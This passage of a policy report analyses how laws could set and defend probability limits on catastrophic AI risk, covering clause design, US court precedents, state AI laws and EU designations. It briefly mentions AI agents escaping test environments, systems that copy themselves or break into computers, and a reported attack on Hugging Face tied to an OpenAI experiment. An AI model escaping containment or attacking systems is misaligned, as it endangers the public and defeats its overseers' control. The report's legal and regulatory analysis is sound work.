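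The third defense of a limit is that requiring evidence would improve the methods. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum that making developers demonstrate safety would push them to do more research on predictable and controllable systems. A limit based on the mean would reward such research directly. If new evidence in the lognormal example left the median at 1 in 100,000 but lowered the 95th percentile from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the mean would fall to about 2.7 in 100,000 and the model would comply.

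Companies could also get under the limit by choosing favorable assumptions, which is cheaper than research. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor can easily steer the final result. They also expect regulators to need their own estimates. If regulators can't make them, companies could respond to a limit with more sophisticated paperwork but no better knowledge of the risk.

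Russell's Senate statement offers an alternative for behavior that developers can define precisely. It proposes banning systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and requiring proof before release that a system will do neither. A law could combine these bans with a probability limit for harms that depend on how people use a model. Proof would be difficult, but regulators could investigate a specific forbidden act without estimating the chance of extinction.

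### What a workable clause would have to specify

A clause saying only that "the probability of catastrophe must not exceed 1 in 10,000" would leave most of the important decisions to whoever applied it. The choices below are examples, and a legislature could reasonably make others.

| What the clause must specify | Example choice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An incident that kills more than 1,000 people | People mean different things by "catastrophe" |
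| Period | Each year the model remains in use | A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 grows to about 1 in 1,000 over a decade |
| Place | Anywhere in the world | Developers serve customers in many countries |
| Causation | Deaths that would not have occurred without the model, excluding indirect effects such as unemployment | Almost any later disaster could have some connection to AI |
| Baseline | The absolute increase over a fixed level of risk without frontier AI | Each release could look harmless beside the previous one |
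| Total risk | A cap for all covered models, with a rule for sharing it | Twenty compliant models could produce 20 times the intended risk |
| Statistic | The mean, published with the full range | A developer could choose whichever figure passes |
| Estimator | Independent teams with access to company and government data | Developers have a reason to produce low estimates |
| Missing evidence | Treated as exceeding the limit | A developer could benefit from not investigating |
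| Consequence | No release until the regulator makes a reasoned decision | An uncertain estimate would otherwise decide the case by itself |
| Revision | A fixed review date, with reasons for any change | Methods will improve, and companies will press for looser limits |

The baseline is especially easy to get wrong. A 5% increase adds 5 in 100,000 to a risk of 1 in 1,000 but only 5 in 100 million to a risk of 1 in a million, so the clause should cap the increase in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues also warn about counting the risk from rivals' future models in the baseline. Each company could then justify reckless behavior by predicting that its competitors would be reckless.

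A one-year horizon fits companies' planning and is easier to assess, but developing a biological weapon may take longer. A law that counted only deaths within a year of a model's release would miss an attack that began with the model's advice and succeeded two years later. The law could instead count those deaths against the year in which the attacker received the advice, but this would make the forecast less certain.

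The clause also needs to say how the calculation method will be chosen. Dutch regulators made their limit for hazardous sites workable by prescribing a single computer program. An AI regulator that did this now would get consistent results from an immature model, and companies could learn to design around the risks it misses. A safer rule would require at least two approved methods and have the regulator explain any large difference between their results.

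Under such a clause, if a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the regulator would decide whether to allow release, and the developer would have to show why release was still justified. The regulator could translate the limit into capability thresholds for routine use and check them against new risk estimates each year. If independent teams began to reach similar estimates for the same model, and their forecasts of smaller incidents proved accurate, legislators would have better grounds for prohibiting release whenever an estimate exceeded the limit.

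## How exposed is each design to challenge in court?

A statutory limit on the probability of catastrophe would be the hardest design to defend in court, because the regulator would need clear authority to set the number and evidence to support it. The EU's compute presumption looks the most secure, since an EU court has upheld similar presumptions. Disclosure laws face free-speech claims. States can sue developers that set their own thresholds and mislead the public about them. Most of the AI cases began in 2026 and have not reached a final ruling.

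| Design | Likeliest ground of challenge | Likeliest challenger | What a successful challenger gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | The Commission misread the evidence or skipped a required procedure | The developer | Annulment of the decision |
| Developers' own thresholds | A company misled the public, or agreed with rivals to hold back | A state or customers | Court-ordered changes or money |
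| Disclosure law | The state is forcing companies to express opinions | A developer | A block on part of the law |
| Federal standards or approval | The agency exceeded its authority or skipped a required procedure | A developer | A new decision or rule |
| Probability limit | The evidence does not support the number or the estimate | A developer | A new limit, or none |

### When officials treat advice as a rule

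US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version. The law exempts "general statements of policy", as Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* explains, so an agency can issue an advisory number quickly. The agency can lose that exemption by applying the number as if it were law.

The FDA set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a carcinogen that mold produces in corn. It took no comments and called the level a nonbinding statement of enforcement policy. Consumer advocates sued, and in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) the D.C. Circuit held that the level was a binding rule, which the FDA had adopted unlawfully without taking comments. The agency's own regulations described action levels in mandatory terms, and it had told producers to seek exemptions when their corn exceeded the level, which would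 have been unnecessary if the level were only advisory.

Judge Kenneth Starr, in a partial dissent, preferred a test based on a number's effect in later proceedings. Under that test, an action level is merely a policy if the FDA must still prove in each case that the food is unsafe. The majority's test depends more on how officials write and behave, so an agency can create a binding rule by accident.

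The same could happen to an AI regulator. Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an advisory limit of 1 in 10,000, then blocked every model above it unless the developer obtained an exemption. A developer could persuade a court to set the limit aside without disputing the number. The regulator could then adopt the same figure again after taking comments, or keep it as guidance and justify each decision separately. The *Limerick* ruling on nuclear plants shows the opposite risk, since the NRC lost when it used a policy statement to avoid examining a particular case.

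The administration's current practice of holding back models is harder to attack on this ground, because the administration has published no numerical threshold. A developer could still argue that an unexplained refusal is arbitrary, but it would have to sue an agency whose cooperation it needs for its next release.

### Authority and evidence for a binding number

The leading case on binding risk limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the benzene decision. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, and in 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest level that industry could feasibly achieve.

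The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, which only some of the justices in the majority joined. It required OSHA to find, before regulating, that existing exposure posed a "significant risk" and that the new limit would reduce it. The agency had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from breathing gasoline vapor significant.

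The opinion allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them, and it did not require scientific certainty or a precise calculation. Other justices in the majority had different reasons. According to ELR's summary of *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Lewis Powell also wanted the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust and held that the statute did not require a cost-benefit comparison.

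The significant-risk test can leave a plausible danger mostly unregulated. When OSHA considered cottonseed mills in 1985, medical experts agreed that the dust was biologically active and unanimously recommended monitoring workers' health. OSHA still found too little evidence of a significant risk that would be reduced by lower exposure limits, according to a Justice Department brief.

An AI regulator would be in a worse position, because it has no equivalent of the leukemia studies. If a statute required the regulator to prove that a model's risk was significant, the regulator would lose whenever the evidence was evenly balanced.

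The benzene test came from the wording of one statute, so Congress can write a law that sets a different test. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. With a compute threshold that only triggers testing, the regulator would not have to prove significant risk at all.

### Who decides what "acceptable" means?

For 40 years, US courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still consider the agency's view, but they must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

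The decision left agencies more freedom when Congress deliberately grants it, for example by telling an agency to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons. "Acceptable" and "unreasonable" risk are similarly flexible, but a judge could still find that a particular number falls outside what Congress meant.

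The July version of the FRONTIER Act weighs a model's catastrophic risk against its benefits. If the regulator issued a rule that no model may exceed a risk of 1 in 10,000, whatever its benefits, a developer could argue that the rule contradicts the act's definition of acceptable mitigation, and would probably win. If a statute required the regulator to "set by rule the maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe", developers would have much less basis for a challenge.

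The wording matters even more for emergency orders. A judge would decide independently whether an "imminent" catastrophic risk includes an attack that is still a year away. *Loper Bright* did not remove deference to agencies' factual and scientific findings, but Anthropic's draft bill would do that too.

Developers could also argue that Congress had delegated too much power. In the benzene case, Justice William Rehnquist thought the statute gave OSHA too little guidance to be constitutional. The Supreme Court has since been more permissive. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telecommunications program that relies partly on a private administrator, because Congress had given enough guidance and the agency kept control. That ruling helps bills that use private verifiers, as long as officials make the final decisions.

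### A risk number that works as a presumption

American air pollution law has used a rebuttable risk number since 1989. The Clean Air Act required limits on hazardous pollutants to provide an "ample margin of safety". When the EPA abandoned stricter limits on vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic, the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the EPA had to prohibit all emissions of any carcinogen without a known safe level. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in July 1987, holding that "safe" does not mean free of risk. But it also ruled that the EPA must decide what is safe without considering cost, which it may consider only when adding a further margin.

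The EPA responded with a two-step method, which it first applied to benzene emissions:

1. It presumes that a risk is acceptable if the most exposed person's lifetime chance of cancer from the pollutant is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. It can reach a different conclusion after considering other evidence, such as the number of people exposed, other illnesses and the uncertainty of the estimate.
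2. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

The first figure assumes 70 years of exposure, so it equals roughly 1 in 700,000 a year.

In 1990 Congress preserved the method and told the EPA to consider further limits for certain sources whenever the remaining risk to the most exposed person was 1 in a million or more. Environmental groups later argued that this required the EPA to bring the risk below that figure. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA did not have to, so in this report's terms 1 in a million was a trigger threshold, not an acceptance limit.

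An AI law could copy this structure. A regulator might presume that a model is acceptable if its estimated yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 and unacceptable if the risk is higher, while letting either side present further evidence. A developer would then gain little by showing that an estimate should be 0.9 instead of 1.1 in 10,000, because neither figure would settle the matter. But the regulator would still lack the kind of data the EPA has. The EPA can measure emissions and estimate the effect of a dose from studies of workers and animals.

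### Disclosure as compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from having to express the government's preferred message, and sometimes from having to speak at all. Courts generally allow a state to make sellers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. They are much stricter when a law forces a company to give opinions on controversial subjects.

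*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state argued that the reports were ordinary consumer information. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that they would force companies to reveal their views on contested political questions. It found this reporting requirement probably unconstitutional, and in 2025 California agreed not to enforce it.

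SB 53 is easier to defend because it concerns physical danger from a company's own product. The duty to report incidents seems fairly safe because it concerns facts, such as whether an agent escaped from a test environment. The duties to explain how a company sets its thresholds and to summarize its risk assessments are more exposed because both require judgments about uncertain risks.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) may be a closer precedent than *X Corp.* In that case, the same court blocked a duty to assess how online services might expose children to harmful content. California could argue that its AI law targets weapons and loss of control, not lawful speech. A developer could respond that a model's help with a weapon also consists of words. The state has the better argument, but a court could uphold the incident-reporting requirement and strike down some of the required risk summaries.

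xAI is already testing a related law, AB 2013, which makes developers describe their training data. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that the company called it an "unconstitutional trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A district court refused to block the law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's request that the Ninth Circuit uphold that refusal. A ruling for xAI would encourage a challenge to SB 53, although SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets.

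A stricter law, such as one that requires a safeguard or bans an unreasonably dangerous release, can be less vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge because it regulates what a company does rather than what it says.

### Can Washington override state laws?

Federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. The president cannot preempt a state law by executive order alone. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. The task force may argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that federal law preempts them.

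The suits so far have mostly relied on other grounds:

| State law | Main constitutional claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" | The federal government says it violates equal protection | Enforcement against xAI paused; the state has repealed and replaced the law |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | xAI says it compels speech and takes trade secrets | Injunction denied; xAI has appealed |
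| Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images | xAI says it restricts speech | Injunction denied in September 2026; xAI has appealed |

The Justice Department joined xAI's Colorado case in April 2026, objecting that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by July. A suit can therefore weaken a law without a final ruling if legislators decide to avoid litigation.

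Minnesota's law, which lets the state seek $500,000 per violation, held up better, even though the Justice Department supported xAI there too (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown irreparable harm. A developer that now asked for an emergency block on SB 53, which took effect in January, would have the same problem.

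None of these cases concerns SB 53, and a preemption claim against it would be weak under current law because Congress has passed no statute on catastrophic AI risk. The commerce argument has also become harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's animal-welfare rules for pork sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were outside California.

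Congress could override state AI laws at any time. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Such a bill threatens SB 53 more than the task force's lawsuits do.

### Who can contest an EU designation?

A developer normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, including a decision to designate a model as posing systemic risk or to reject the developer's rebuttal. Anyone else must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which is very difficult. A campaign group that thinks the Commission wrongly exempted a model would usually have no standing, so almost all the litigation pressure comes from developers. In the Netherlands,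 residents could ask a court to annul a zoning plan that broke the risk limit.

EU judges check whether the Commission followed the procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right and avoided a "manifest error of assessment", but they do not normally replace its technical judgment with their own. Under the *Tetra Laval* judgment of 2005, they also check that the evidence is reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. A developer would have little chance arguing that another benchmark was slightly better, but a good chance if the Commission had ignored a major test result. The court reviews fines more fully and can cancel, reduce or increase them.

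A case about another digital law suggests how a court would treat the compute presumption. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption that its size made it a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act. In July 2024 the General Court ruled that ByteDance's arguments did not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The Commission's guidelines apply the same test to AI models.

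In September 2025 the court also rejected a challenge by Zalando, an online fashion retailer, to its status as a very large platform. The threshold was 45 million users, and Zalando said only about 30 million counted. But it could not show which of its 83 million users had seen other sellers' products and which had not, so the Commission could count them all. Poor records of training compute would hurt an AI developer in the same way.

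The Commission is more vulnerable on procedure. The same month, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because it had set the method for counting users in individual decisions instead of a delegated act. The ruling resembles the American one on aflatoxin. A developer could make a similar argument if the Commission classified models with a capability benchmark it had never formally adopted.

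A lawsuit does not suspend an EU decision unless the court grants interim relief, which it refused to grant ByteDance. A developer would normally have to keep testing and reporting while its case continued.

### Developers' own words as evidence

A threshold that a company sets for itself creates no direct right to sue, but the company's statements about it can still lead to litigation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, partly on the grounds that the company had misled the public. The California Attorney General says OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, yet learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when the victim reported it days later. In the complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade.

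Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had gone further four days earlier. They asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) builds much of its case from the defendants' own warnings:

- In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".
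- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%.
- Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.
- A Google DeepMind paper listed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege five practices are unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

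The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but weaker evidence that any one company broke the law, because most concern AI as a whole and some are years old. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can count as a loss the staff time it spent responding to the conduct it challenges.

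The companies may reply that California chose to regulate catastrophic risk through SB 53, but that alone would probably not defeat an unfair-competition claim. Under a 1999 ruling of the state's Supreme Court, another statute blocks such a claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does not say that a developer who publishes a framework may release any model it likes. But without a legal threshold, a judge would have to decide how much risk is too much and then supervise an entire industry. Most judges would be reluctant to do that, so a complete freeze is unlikely.

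Both suits could lead companies to promise less and warn less. But saying less also carries legal risks, because securities law requires a company that sells shares to disclose serious dangers to its business, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

Common thresholds would be legally safer if a public authority imposed them than if developers negotiated them privately. Antitrust law generally lets a company restrain itself but may treat an agreement among competitors as a conspiracy. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for allegedly agreeing to slow AI progress (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*).

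### Does litigation delay safety or improve it?

The benzene case supports both views. OSHA took until 1987 to replace the limit that the Court struck down, and until then workers could lawfully breathe ten times as much benzene as that limit allowed. The public health researchers Nicholson and Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the excess exposure during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukemia deaths. Fear of losing in court can also slow later rules. In 2012, Congress's auditors found that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

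But the second benzene rule rested on much better evidence. OSHA estimated that a career of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at the new one. The new limit was 1 part per million, the same as in the first rule, but OSHA could now show how much it would reduce the risk. The vinyl chloride ruling also led to a method that the EPA still uses, and *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* forced the government to consider the period when doses from the Yucca Mountain repository would peak.

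A regulator has more reason to spend longer on its evidence when a defeat in court would leave it without a threshold for longer. If a hurried rule has a 50% chance of losing, and a loss means four years without a threshold, the expected delay is two years. If an extra year of preparation cuts the chance of losing to 10%, the expected delay falls to 1 + (0.1 × 4) = 1.4 years, so the preparation is worthwhile. If a loss would mean only eight months without a threshold, the hurried rule is the better choice, because its expected delay is four months and the preparation alone would take a year.

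Long court delays are especially harmful for frontier AI, because developers replace their models every few months and a ruling may concern systems that nobody uses any more. This supports having fast courts and keeping a threshold in force during a challenge, more than it supports shielding regulators from review. ByteDance got its judgment in eight months and had to obey the law throughout. A wrongly regulated developer would lose money, but an eight-month delay would be easier to reverse than a catastrophe.
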